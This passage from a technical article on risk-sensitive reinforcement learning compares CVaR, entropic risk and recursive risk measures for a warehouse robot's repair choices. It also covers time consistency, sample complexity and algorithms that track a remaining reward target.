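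The choice of repair affects only the last factor, which is also the only factor that remains after the fault. Whichever repair makes that factor smaller is therefore better both at the start and after the fault. Depending on β, the robot may prefer a bold or a cautious repair, but its preference is the same at both times.

At β = 0.01, the factor is 0.819 for the safe repair and 0.786 for the gamble, so the robot gambles. At β = 0.02, the factors are 0.670 and 0.736, respectively, so it chooses the safe repair. Its choice switches at about β = 0.0151. The scores below are converted back into points.

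| Objective | Safe plan, at the start | Gambling plan, at the start | Safe repair, after the fault | Gamble, after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 10% | 20 | 30 | 20 | −60 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 20 | 24.1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.02 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 20 | 15.3 |

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Define the score at time t as ρₜ(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX) | t], where the bar means "given what the agent knows at time t". Putting the score at t+1 into the score at t gives

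ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(ln E[exp(−βX) | t+1]) | t]

The inner exponential and logarithm cancel, leaving the average at time t of an average taken at time t+1. This equals the average taken directly at time t, so the right-hand side is ρₜ(X) and the recursion holds.

Reward already collected drops out as well, since it multiplies exp(−βX) by the same factor for every remaining option. With no discounting, the best score still obtainable from state s is therefore

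Vₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−βVₜ₊₁(s′)) }

where r(s, a) is the reward, the sum runs over next states s′, and V is zero at the end of the episode. Each next state contributes its own term, with a weight that is never negative, so the agent can maximise V in each state separately. This is the risk-averse counterpart of the Bellman equation.

### Why other measures reverse

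Acciaio and Penner report that, under a mild continuity condition, a designer who starts with CVaR cannot make the objective time-consistent by choosing other convex risk measures for later times.

The robot's choice of repair depends on what it would have earned if the fault had never happened, as a change to the fault example shows. Suppose an episode without a fault now returns 25 instead of 100. Under the plan to gamble, the worst 10% of outcomes are the −60 (1%) and returns of 25 (9%), so the plan scores 16.5. The safe plan still scores 20, so the robot now plans to repair safely.

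No single measure applied after a fault can be consistent with the plan preferred at the start in both cases. When the normal return is 25, the safe plan is better at the start, so consistency requires the later measure to value the gamble below 20. When the normal return is 100, the gambling plan is better at the start, so the value must be above 20.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove how few measures avoid this problem. They consider bounded returns and measures with the following properties:

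- A return of zero scores zero, a return that is at least as good in every circumstance never scores lower, and adding a known sum raises the score by that sum.
- The score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total return, a property called law invariance.
- Any possible loss, however unlikely, makes a return that is otherwise zero score below zero.
- The family is time-consistent.

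They also assume that the environment supplies a new, continuously distributed random draw at each of infinitely many steps. Under these assumptions, only entropic families with the same β at every time qualify. These include the mean (β = 0), the worst case (β infinite), and risk-seeking versions with negative β.

The proof starts from a small fair coin flip that wins or loses ε. Adding some fixed payment makes the flip worth zero. By law invariance and consistency, the same payment works at every later time, whatever has happened before. A sequence of these compensated flips is a random walk that is worth its starting value under any stopping rule. Stopping the walk at suitable points reproduces any bounded gamble as closely as desired. The payment for tiny flips therefore determines the value of every such gamble, and entropic risk with a suitable β gives the same values.

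*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves the result for an episode of two steps, so keeping episodes short does not avoid it.

Under the theorem, a designer who wants consistency without entropic risk has two options. One is to drop the requirement that adding a known sum to the return raises the score by exactly that sum. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, with strict monotonicity and some continuity, the certainty equivalent under any continuous, strictly increasing utility is then consistent. The utility that doubles losses is an example. But the utility must apply to the total return, so the agent must remember what it has already earned.

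The other way to get consistency is to let the score depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Beiglböck and colleagues point out that law invariance ignores timing. It requires two prizes with the same odds to have the same score at the start, even if one is decided at the first step and the other at the second. Without that requirement, a designer can build a consistent family by applying almost any one-step measure recursively, but this changes what the agent optimises. Law invariance seems reasonable for a robot whose owner cares only about final totals, and less so if early news allows someone to prepare.

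The theorem covers all bounded returns. It implies that a CVaR agent must reverse its plan in some task, but a particular robot may never face such a task, as in the version with a safe return of 35.

### Keeping the whole distribution does not help

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of future returns in each state, while ordinary methods estimate only the average. CVaR depends on that distribution, but knowing it may not be enough for an agent to optimise CVaR exactly by working backwards.

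Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that planning backward from the last step can't optimize every score of the return distribution, even if the algorithm stores exact distributions. Such an algorithm chooses in each state the action whose distribution of future returns scores best. This finds the optimal policy in every undiscounted MDP with a finite number of steps if the score is the mean or an exponential utility. Any other score that works must rank policies in the same order as one of these, provided it changes only slightly when the distribution moves slightly in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

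The argument rests on two requirements. The first is independence, which means that if one distribution scores higher than another, mixing each with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. CVaR violates this in the fault example, where the third distribution is the normal return. It ranks the gamble higher when the normal return is 100 but the safe repair higher when it is 25. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous score that meets this requirement ranks distributions by the average of some utility.

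The second requirement is that adding the same sum to every return must not reverse the order either, because the algorithm chooses an action without knowing what the agent has already earned. Only linear and exponential utilities meet this requirement. The utility that doubles losses fails, since 100 points from an earlier job changed the warehouse robot's best route.

So better knowledge of the future doesn't solve the problem. In the fault state, the algorithm knows the exact distribution of the gamble, but it has to choose a repair before it takes into account whether a normal episode returns 100 or 25. Adding the reward so far to the state helps, but it takes much more computation. Marthe and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict their theorem, because it changes the MDP. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) makes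 the same addition to the state for a broad class of whole-return measures, which otherwise have such backward equations only in special cases.

Distributional methods remain useful for estimating the CVaR of a fixed policy. They may also stabilise training, and Marthe and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on measures such as CVaR sometimes achieve better average returns in experiments. But such an agent is not guaranteed to have the best CVaR.

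### Changing β during an episode

The proof for entropic risk relied on a fixed β. If the coefficient is β at time t and β′ at time t+1, the exponential and the logarithm no longer cancel. They leave the inner average raised to the power β/β′, which changes it unless β = β′.

The robot's plan in the fault example then reverses under entropic risk too. With β = 0.01 at the start and 0.02 after a fault, the robot plans to gamble if a fault occurs, but repairs safely when one does. With the two coefficients swapped, it plans to repair safely but gambles.

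Acciaio and Penner prove that, for coefficients set in advance, the family is consistent only if they are all equal. They also show that half of the consistency condition still holds if β only rises or only falls. When β only rises, a return that will be at least as good as a sure amount in every state tomorrow is also at least as good today. The agent may abandon a planned gamble for a sure amount, but not a planned sure amount for a gamble. When β only falls, the opposite holds.

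A rising β is therefore safer than a falling one when one of the options is a sure amount. The result is less informative about a choice between two gambles. It still suggests caution with any controller that lowers β once conditions look calm, since the agent may then take gambles that the original plan avoided. Discounting can also cause reversals, because it changes the size of later rewards relative to β.

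### A CVaR level that varies

Defenders of whole-return CVaR reply that the robot reversed its plan because it used the 10% level again after the fault, which the original objective did not require.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, restate a theorem that makes the reply precise. For a fixed policy, the CVaR of the return at level τ splits into CVaRs at other levels, one for each next state:

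CVaR_τ(X) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′)·ξ(s′)·CVaR_{τξ(s′)}(X | s′)

Here ξ(s′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of next state s′. It lies between 0 and 1/τ, and the altered probabilities must sum to one. In the original example, the adversary multiplies the probability of a fault by 10 and that of a normal episode by 0. The level after a fault is then 10% × 10 = 100%, and CVaR at 100% is the mean. The gamble has a mean return of 30 and the safe repair 20, so the robot gambles as planned.

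Whether the plan is inconsistent therefore depends on the later objective used for comparison. The plan conflicts with a new CVaR at 10%, but it agrees with the CVaR at 100% that the original objective implies for that branch. If the owner cares about the worst tenth of all jobs, the robot is right to gamble. If each fault puts a different person at risk, the owner may want the 10% level to apply anew to each person, but then CVaR of the total return was the wrong objective from the start.

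*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* compares a hedging agent trained on the CVaR of the total return with one trained on a time-consistent objective. The whole-return agent had lower risk at the end of the full period. Over shorter horizons the time-consistent agent had lower risk, and the whole-return agent's risk rose as the horizon shrank. The paper treats this result as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives. This argument is persuasive for a trader who may have to close the position early or report its risk along the way, but much less so for one who will certainly hold it to the end.

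The reply is limited because the varying level depends on the plan as well as the state. When a normal episode returns 25, the worst 10% of outcomes under the safe plan include the whole fault branch, so the level after a fault is 100%. Under the gambling plan, the worst 10% include only the −60 outcome, which is a tenth of the branch, so the level is 10%. No single level applies to both repairs, so the decomposition doesn't contradict the impossibility result for CVaR.

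This also causes problems for algorithms that use the decomposition to search for a policy. One widely used method works backwards and stores the best action for every combination of state and level. In the example with a normal return of 25, it calculates a score of 22.5, although no policy scores more than 20. The calculated score is too high because the method lets the robot pick the best repair for each level the adversary could choose, whereas the real robot has to commit to one repair. The adversary's best choice is a level of 50%, where both repairs score 20, so the method may return the gamble, whose true score is 16.5.

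Godbout and Durand trace the method's known failures to this kind of gap between the calculated score and the true one. They show that the calculated score is never too low, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. Chávez and Li note that the equations hold only for evaluating a policy. Godbout and Durand also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every initial level, whatever algorithm computes it. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

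## Applying the risk measure at every step

A designer who wants a plan that never reverses, but prefers CVaR or another OCE to entropic risk, can apply the measure afresh at every step. The value of a state is then the immediate reward plus the discounted OCE of the next state's value:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ·OCE(V(s′)) }

Here the next state s′ is drawn from p(s′ | s, a). Replacing the OCE with the mean gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

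The rest of the episode enters the equation only through V(s′), and an OCE never falls when its input rises, so the objective is time-consistent. In the fault example, an agent using recursive CVaR at 10% plans the safe repair from the start and still prefers it after a fault.

The equation also has only one solution. Suppose two sets of values differ by at most d. Adding d to every value adds d to the OCE, so the two OCEs also differ by at most d, and after discounting by at most γd. Repeated updates therefore shrink any error towards zero. The maximising action depends only on s, so the best policy is stationary, meaning it picks the same action whenever the agent is in the same state. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) prove this for very general state spaces in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*. If the episode has a fixed length, the best action can also depend on the time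 left.

Value iteration solves the equation by guessing a value for every state and repeatedly updating the guesses. In this example, γ = 0.9 and the risk measure is CVaR at 20%. A robot at a corner can use a ramp, which earns 1 point and leads to a state currently estimated at 10 (probability 0.9) or 0 (probability 0.1). It can also go round, which earns nothing and leads to a state estimated at 7. The worst 20% of outcomes on the ramp are half zeros and half tens, so their average is 5 and the ramp scores 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Going round scores 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The update therefore sets the corner's value to 6.3 and its action to going round. A risk-neutral robot would score the ramp at 9.1 and take it.

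If every reward lies between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 10. If every value estimate starts at 5, the error falls below 0.01 after 59 rounds of updates.

### Ten small risks

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each of which loses 1 point with probability 0.1. The average total is −1. The worst 10% of totals average −2.85, and they include all cases with three or more losses and some of those with two.

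Recursive CVaR at 10% gives the task a value of −10. At the last step, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those with the loss, so the step has a value of −1. Each earlier step adds another −1 for the same reason. The total equals the return when all ten losses occur, which has probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. An agent with this objective would accept a certain loss of 9 points to avoid a task that loses 1 point on average.

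Entropic risk at β = 1 gives −ln(0.9 + 0.1e) = −0.159 per step and −1.59 in total, whether the designer applies it once or at every step. (Discounting breaks this equality.)

| CVaR level | Applied once to the total | Applied at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.85 | −10 |
| 20% | −2.42 | −5 |
| 50% | −1.70 | −2 |

The gap arises because independent losses partly average out over a long task. CVaR of the total reflects this averaging, but recursive CVaR is calculated as if every step went badly. With 100 such steps instead of ten, CVaR of the total at 10% is about −15.5 and the recursive version is −100.

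A designer can compensate by raising the level. In the ten-step task, recursive CVaR at about 35% gives the same −2.85 as whole-return CVaR at 10%. But the right conversion depends on the number of steps and the probabilities at each step, so a level that suits one task may be badly wrong in another.

Good outcomes contribute to the recursive CVaR score as well as bad ones. For this reason, Du, Wang and Huang (2022) warn in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* against treating recursive CVaR as ordinary CVaR at a much smaller level, τ raised to the number of steps. With τ = 20% and ten steps, for example, the recursive score is −5, but the worst 0.2¹⁰ of totals (about one in ten million) average −8.1.

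### When recursion permits more risk

Applying the risk measure at every step is not always more cautious than applying it once to the total loss. Suppose both objectives use CVaR at 10%, and a job has two equally likely cases. In the first, it loses 20 points for certain. In the second, it loses 100 points with probability 1% and otherwise nothing.

After the first step, the branch with the rare disaster has a CVaR of 0.01 × (−100)/0.1 = −10, and the other branch has −20. The worst 10% at the first step is −20, which is the recursive score. Over the whole job, the disaster has a probability of 0.5%, so the worst 10% of totals average (0.005 × (−100) + 0.095 × (−20))/0.1 = −24. If the agent could avoid the job by accepting a fixed loss of 22 points, the whole-return agent would do so, while the recursive agent would take the job and the chance of losing 100.

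The recursion reduced the disaster branch to a single value of −10. Because this was better than −20, the loss of 100 no longer counted at the first step. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) shows that applying the same measure repeatedly can give a higher or a lower estimate of risk than applying it once. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) instead treats the recursive value as the true risk, which a measure of the total can overstate or understate.

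A designer can build a recursion that never understates whole-return risk, but the order of the steps matters. Iancu and colleagues prove that applying CVaR at the first step and the worst case at the last is always at least as cautious as CVaR of the total, while the reverse order is not. In this job the safe order scores −100 and the unsafe order −20, against −24 for the total. They also characterise the tightest safe bound among recursions built from coherent measures, which include CVaR. For this job, even that bound is −100. Guaranteeing caution can therefore overstate risk by far more than the understatement it prevents, in this case by 76 rather than 4.

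### An adversary at every step

The worst-case form of CVaR explains both examples. The adversary now acts at every step: it looks at the state and the agent's action and then changes the probabilities of the next states, within the usual cap of 1/τ. Putting this into the value equation gives

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p̄ of Σ p̄(s′)·V(s′) }

where p̄ must satisfy p̄(s′) ≤ p(s′ | s, a)/τ. This is the equation of a robust MDP, in which the agent maximises its average return under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that the equivalence holds for the task as a whole, not just for a single step.

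In the ten-step task, the adversary can raise the chance of a loss from 10% to 100% at every step, which raises the probability of ten losses from one in ten billion to 1. The adversary for whole-return CVaR can multiply a probability by at most 10 over the entire episode, so it can raise the probability of ten losses only to one in a billion.

In the job with the rare disaster, the adversary for the total has the advantage because it can raise the probability of disaster from 0.5% to 5% and put the other 95% on the loss of 20. The stepwise adversary can't do both, because at least 90% of any probability it moves to the disaster branch stays on the harmless outcome there.

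For entropic risk, a relative-entropy penalty at each step replaces the cap on the adversary. Relative entropies add up along an episode, so the penalties for ten steps sum to the penalty for the whole sequence. Without discounting, the step-by-step adversary therefore faces the same problem as the whole-episode adversary. At β = 1, the adversary raises the chance of each loss to 23%. This lowers the average total to −2.32, and adding the penalties, which total 0.73, again gives a score of −1.59.

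In the robust form, 1/τ is the largest factor by which the model may understate any transition probability. Recursive CVaR at 50% scores the ten-step task at −2, which is the average if the true chance of each loss is 20%. At 10%, it guards against a model that understates probabilities by up to a factor of ten at every step.

This protection makes sense against an opponent who can respond to each move, or when one hidden cause, such as a wet floor, makes every step more dangerous. It is excessive when the errors are unrelated, since ten separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. It also ignores links between errors. A wind may make one side of a building more dangerous and the other side safer, but the adversary can make both sides more dangerous. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative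 Model*, use the technical term rectangularity for this freedom, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another.

The guarantee applies to the average return under altered probabilities and does not directly limit the tail of the total return when the model is right. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) finds that, for suitably chosen sets of alternative probabilities, solving the robust problem is equivalent to optimising some risk measure of the total cost. But that measure is generally not the one the designer started with. For the ten-step task at 10%, it is the worst possible total.

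### Learning from samples

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them. Xu and colleagues gave the first general analysis of this problem for recursive OCEs, with an agent that acts in episodes of fixed length. Their algorithm, OCE-VI, estimates the probabilities from past episodes and adds a bonus to the value of each action to encourage exploration. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

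The exploration bonus is proportional to |u(−n)|, where n is the number of steps left and each reward is at most 1. A more risk-averse utility therefore gives a larger bonus, so the agent explores more during training. This is a drawback if the agent trains on real equipment.

Xu and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total value lost over all episodes compared with the best policy. Their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is the best possible rate. But for CVaR at a small level τ, the bound also grows exponentially with episode length, because it contains the factor τ^(−(n+1)/2), where n is now the full length of an episode. For ten steps at τ = 10%, this factor is about 316,000, whereas the corresponding factor in their lower bound is about 3. Part of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Du and colleagues show that recursive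 CVaR can depend heavily on a state the agent seldom reaches, and the agent has to reach that state to learn about it.

Mortensen and Talebi remove this obstacle by assuming a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. Their algorithm, MB-OCE-VI, requests the same number of samples for every pair of state and action, uses the observed frequencies as its model, and runs value iteration on it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples that suffices to learn all values to within ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

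S·A·u(−H)² / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return. The term u(−H) appears because H is the largest possible shortfall, so |u(−H)| limits how far a single sample can move the estimate. A policy within ε of the best takes a further factor of 1/(1 − γ)², since small errors in the values can lead to worse choices at every step.

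The increase over the risk-neutral figure depends heavily on the utility. At γ = 0.9, CVaR at 10% multiplies that figure by 100, and entropic risk at β = 0.1 multiplies it by about 3. At γ = 0.99, the factor is still 100 for CVaR but about 4.9 million for entropic risk. A better algorithm can't entirely avoid this growth, because Mortensen and Talebi cite an earlier lower bound for entropic risk that is also exponential in H.

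For recursive CVaR, Deng and colleagues proved that a number of samples proportional to 1/τ² is enough and that at least a number proportional to 1/τ is necessary. Mortensen and Talebi derive a lower bound proportional to 1/τ² and conclude that this is the correct rate. At that rate, lowering τ from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many samples. Their lower bound grows more slowly with the horizon than the earlier one, so it is larger only when τ is small enough.

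This lower bound is hard to reconcile with a direct calculation. Suppose a good next state is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the bad one has probability τ/2, so that CVaR is 5. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20,000 samples at τ = 1% and about 200,000 at τ = 0.1%, a tenfold increase where 1/τ² scaling would give a hundredfold one. The same should hold more generally, because about τN of N samples fall in the tail. The error in CVaR is therefore of the order of H/√(τN) for any next-state values between 0 and H, and value iteration magnifies it by at most 1/(1 − γ). For a fixed horizon and small ε, a number of samples proportional to 1/τ then seems to be enough, so the 1/τ² figure is sufficient but probably not necessary.

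The impossibility result for utilities that reach minus infinity has a simple proof. From a starting state, the agent moves to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the bad state gives none. If p = 1, the starting state has value γH. If p is slightly below 1, the worst possible return is 0, so the value under the worst-case utility drops to 0. Other utilities of this kind also produce a drop that doesn't vanish as p approaches 1.

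An algorithm that has sampled only transitions to the good state can't distinguish the two cases. With p = 0.999999, it needs about 2.3 million samples before it can be right in both cases with 95% confidence. Because p can be even closer to 1, no fixed number of samples is enough for all such tasks. All the randomness occurs in a single step, so the proof also applies to OCEs of the whole return, except for utilities whose OCE is the mean.

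A designer who can rule out extremely small probabilities avoids this problem. Deng and colleagues show that the worst case can be learned from a number of samples proportional to S·A/p_min, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. So an agent can learn to avoid the worst case if someone knows the probability of the rarest relevant event, though for physical accidents that may be the hardest number to find.

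### The case for each objective

Advocates of recursion regard time consistency as a requirement of rationality. Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, list three kinds of behaviour that inconsistent measures can cause. A controller may deliberately seek losses, treat a state as dangerous even though every outcome is favourable, or accept a task as meeting its risk limit when no later outcome can meet it. Their controllers recalculate at every step, so reversals in risk assessment would affect what they do. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that entropic risk can be time-consistent, but object that its exponential can cause numerical problems and turns mild aversion to moderate costs into extreme aversion to large ones.

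Du and colleagues argue for limiting risk at every step on safety grounds. They describe an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment, with workers nearby. A good total return can't make up for a crash, so they want a policy that limits the danger at every stage. They recommend whole-return CVaR for finance, where a bad outcome usually costs money but not lives.

The helicopter example strongly supports controlling risk along the way, but it supports recursive CVaR less strongly. In the job with the rare disaster, the recursive agent was the one that accepted the chance of losing 100. If a crash is unacceptable, designers can express this more clearly by limiting its probability directly. Designers who do want a recursive measure can use Chow and Pavone's compromise, which maximises average performance and uses the recursive score only as a limit. At each step,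 their method chooses an action together with a risk limit for every possible next state.

The practical argument for whole-return measures is that people can understand and check them. Iancu and colleagues point out that a single measure of the total is easy to specify and to calibrate from data. With recursion, a manager has to choose a measure for every future step, and the combined result has no simple relation to any of them. Managers also told them that recursive scores might be "overly conservative". An owner can check a claim about the worst 10% of deliveries against a delivery log, but can't use a log of totals to directly confirm a recursive score of −10 when the only outcome that matches it occurs once in ten billion runs.

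Applying the risk measure at every step suits a designer who distrusts the transition probabilities at each step and can say by roughly what factor they may be wrong. If the designer trusts the model and cares about the distribution of total return, it is more suitable to apply the measure to the whole return.

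## Keeping the whole-return objective by tracking past reward

When the risk measure is applied to the whole return, the best action usually depends on what the agent has already earned. The warehouse robot's best route, for example, changed when it began with 100 points from an earlier job. A memoryless policy, which uses only the present state, can't respond to such differences. A policy that uses the full history can, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For an OCE, the agent only has to remember one extra number instead of the full history.

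### The remaining target

The OCE of the total return G is the largest value over η of η + E[u(G − η)]. Suppose the designer fixes η in advance and treats it as a target. What remains is an ordinary expected utility, and to maximise it the agent needs to know how far it still is from the target. This remaining target b starts at η and falls by each reward r:

b′ = b − r

In their 2025 work on reductions, Kaiwen Wang and colleagues build an augmented MDP whose states are pairs (s, b), where b tracks past reward. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is u(r − b). By then b equals η minus all the earlier rewards, so r − b equals G − η, and the expected total reward in the augmented MDP is exactly E[u(G − η)]. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced the idea for CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extended it to every OCE.

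Their theorem states that for some starting target η*, the policy with the highest average reward in the augmented MDP also has the best possible OCE in the original one, even compared with policies that use the full history. To prove it, write V(η) for the highest average reward from starting target η. The best OCE is a maximum over policies and over η, and two maxima can trade places:

max over policies, max over η { η + E[u(G − η)] } = max over η { η + V(η) }

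For each η, the best policy in the augmented MDP can choose actions using only the current pair (s, b), as in any ordinary MDP. Let η* maximise the right-hand side. The OCE of the corresponding policy is also a maximum over η, so it is at least η* + V(η*), the best possible value.

The designer therefore solves an ordinary planning problem for each starting target and then searches for the best target.

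### The fault example again

In the earlier example, a normal job returns 100. After a fault, which has probability 0.1, the robot chooses between a safe repair (20) and a gamble (40 with probability 0.9, otherwise −60). For CVaR at 10%, the utility is u(t) = min(10t, 0), so maximising it means minimising the average shortfall below the target η. The robot has earned nothing when the fault occurs, so its remaining target is still η.

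| Remaining target | Average shortfall, safe repair | Average shortfall, gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 | Safe repair |
| 28.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | Tie |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | Gamble |
| 100 | 80 | 70 | Gamble |

For b between 20 and 40, the safe repair falls short of b by b − 20, and the gamble falls short by 0.1 × (b + 60) on average. The two shortfalls are equal at b = 26/0.9, or about 28.9.

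The next step is to find the target η with the highest score. For targets up to 100, only episodes with a fault can fall short. These make up a tenth of all episodes, and the utility multiplies shortfalls by 10, so the score is η minus the average shortfall after a fault. The score is 20 at η = 20 and 30 at η = 40. It stays at 30 up to η = 100, then drops because normal episodes also fall short. The robot therefore starts with a target between 40 and 100, gambles after a fault, and gets the score of 30 calculated earlier for that plan.

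If a normal episode returns only 25, targets above 25 incur a large penalty. The best targets are from 20 to 25, and with these the robot repairs safely. The remaining target produces the right choice in both versions because it carries information about the normal return into the fault state, which a single measure applied after the fault does not.

The robot thus responds differently to the same fault with the same odds, depending on one number in its memory. Because that number is part of the policy, a robot that loses it during use no longer follows the policy its designers approved.

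With η fixed, the robot maximises an expected utility and never reverses its plan. If it searched for η again after the fault, it would reset its target to 20 and switch to the safe repair. To keep to the plan, it should choose the target once, at the start of the episode.

The calculation also shows that a CVaR agent becomes risk-neutral when it has fallen far behind its target. If every possible outcome is below the remaining target, the utility is linear over all of them, so the agent compares actions only by their average return. Anyone who finds this alarming in a robot is objecting to whole-return CVaR itself, since any method that optimises it exactly will produce the same behaviour.

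### Learning with a remaining target

Kaiwen Wang and colleagues use the theorem to build two algorithms around existing risk-neutral methods. One uses an optimistic learner, which explores rarely tried actions because it overestimates their value. In each round, the learner gives an optimistic estimate V̂(η) for every starting target η. The algorithm picks the target with the largest η + V̂(η), runs the learner's policy for an episode and returns the data to the learner.

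The guarantee follows from three inequalities. The best possible OCE is at most η* + V̂(η*), because the estimates are optimistic. This is at most the corresponding sum at the chosen target, because the algorithm picks the target with the largest sum. The OCE of the policy the algorithm runs is at least the chosen target plus that policy's true average utility. Together, these inequalities imply that the loss in OCE is at most the gap between the estimated and true average utility, which existing regret bounds control.

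Risk aversion affects this bound through the scale of u. With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is larger than the risk-neutral one by a factor of 1/τ for CVaR (10 at τ = 10%) and (exp(β) − 1)/β for entropic risk (about 29 at β = 5). A model-based learner doesn't need to estimate anything extra to track the remaining target, because it updates the target by a known subtraction.

For CVaR, the factor of 1/τ is too pessimistic in the long run. In *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, Chen (2026) proves that the main term in the regret of an optimistic algorithm of this kind grows only with 1/√τ, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Earlier proofs needed the returns to have a smooth distribution. Chen avoids this by comparing the chosen target with a target of zero. When returns are never negative, a target of zero has no shortfall and scores zero.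 The chosen target must score at least as well, so its estimated average shortfall can't exceed τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, a small average means a small variance.

The improvement can take many episodes to appear, because the lower-order terms in Chen's bound still grow with 1/τ. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps needs about 400 million episodes at τ = 10% before the main term dominates.

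The other algorithm uses policy gradients, which change the policy's parameters in small steps to raise its average reward. These methods don't explore systematically, so the algorithm draws starting targets at random during training, and the theory assumes a finite set of possible total returns. Under standard conditions, the algorithm converges to the best OCE, and the bound grows with the number of possible total returns.

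Apart from estimation error, each update also preserves or raises a lower bound on the policy's OCE. This bound is η plus the policy's average utility, at the best η found. Stopping at a poor target can therefore make a policy look worse than it is, which is the safer error before deployment, but it can't make the policy look better if the averages are accurate.

### A task that defeats every memoryless policy

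Kaiwen Wang and colleagues test both algorithms on a two-state task. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a bold action, which gives a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and a cautious action, which always gives 0.5.

For CVaR at 25%, always being bold and always being cautious both score 0.5. Choosing at random is worse, with a fair coin scoring 0.375. The best policy is bold after a first reward of 0 and cautious after a 1. Its total is 0 with probability 1/8 and 1.5 otherwise, so it scores 0.75. With a starting target of 1.5, a first reward of 0 leaves the target at 1.5, which only the bold action can reach. A first reward of 1 leaves 0.5, which the cautious action always delivers.

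The table gives average scores over ten repetitions of each algorithm, alongside the best memoryless policy.

| Objective | Optimistic algorithm | Policy-gradient algorithm | Best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 25% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus variance | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
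| Entropic, β = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Memory helps with every objective except entropic risk, where rewards already collected don't affect the choice. Because the task was designed so that memoryless policies would do poorly, the results don't show how much memory would help in a typical application.

The researchers also trained neural networks on CVaR at 25% with three policy-gradient methods. All three reached 0.75, but they tended to settle first on a memoryless policy, after about 2,000 steps, and found the best policy only at about 8,000. A team that stopped training at the first plateau would have deployed an agent that ignored its remaining target. Training was less stable and often diverged when the policy network took the target as a plain number, so the researchers gave each possible value its own input.

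### The cost of the extra number

The remaining target can take any value in a range, so a table of values needs a grid of targets. The search over starting targets also needs a grid, because the score can have several plateaus. In the fault example, the score rises to 20, stays flat until η = 28.9 and then climbs to 30. A search that moved uphill in small steps from a low target would stop at the first plateau and return the safe repair.

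Hanzhen Wang and colleagues, who study learning from a fixed dataset, show that the loss from the grid is at most (1 + L) times the grid spacing, where L is the steepest slope of u. For CVaR at 10%, this limit is 11 times the spacing, so a grid of whole points could lower CVaR by up to 11 points. The fault example loses nothing because its best targets include whole numbers.

The extra memory seems to increase computation more than the need for data. Hanzhen Wang and colleagues prove lower bounds on the loss from limited data, and these bounds have the same form for whole-return and recursive OCEs. The dataset doesn't have to cover every remaining target, since an algorithm can replay a recorded episode as if it had started from a different target.

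### Paying the reward along the way

The augmented MDP gives its whole reward at the last step, so the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the result, a notoriously hard learning problem. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out a worse problem when episodes have no fixed end. If value estimates stay bounded, as they do in most practical algorithms, repeated updates drive them all to zero. The older method avoids this only if the estimates start within a narrow class of unbounded functions.

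Muni and colleagues solve both problems by paying the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall. With b⁺ for b when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the reward without discounting is

b⁺ − (b − r)⁺

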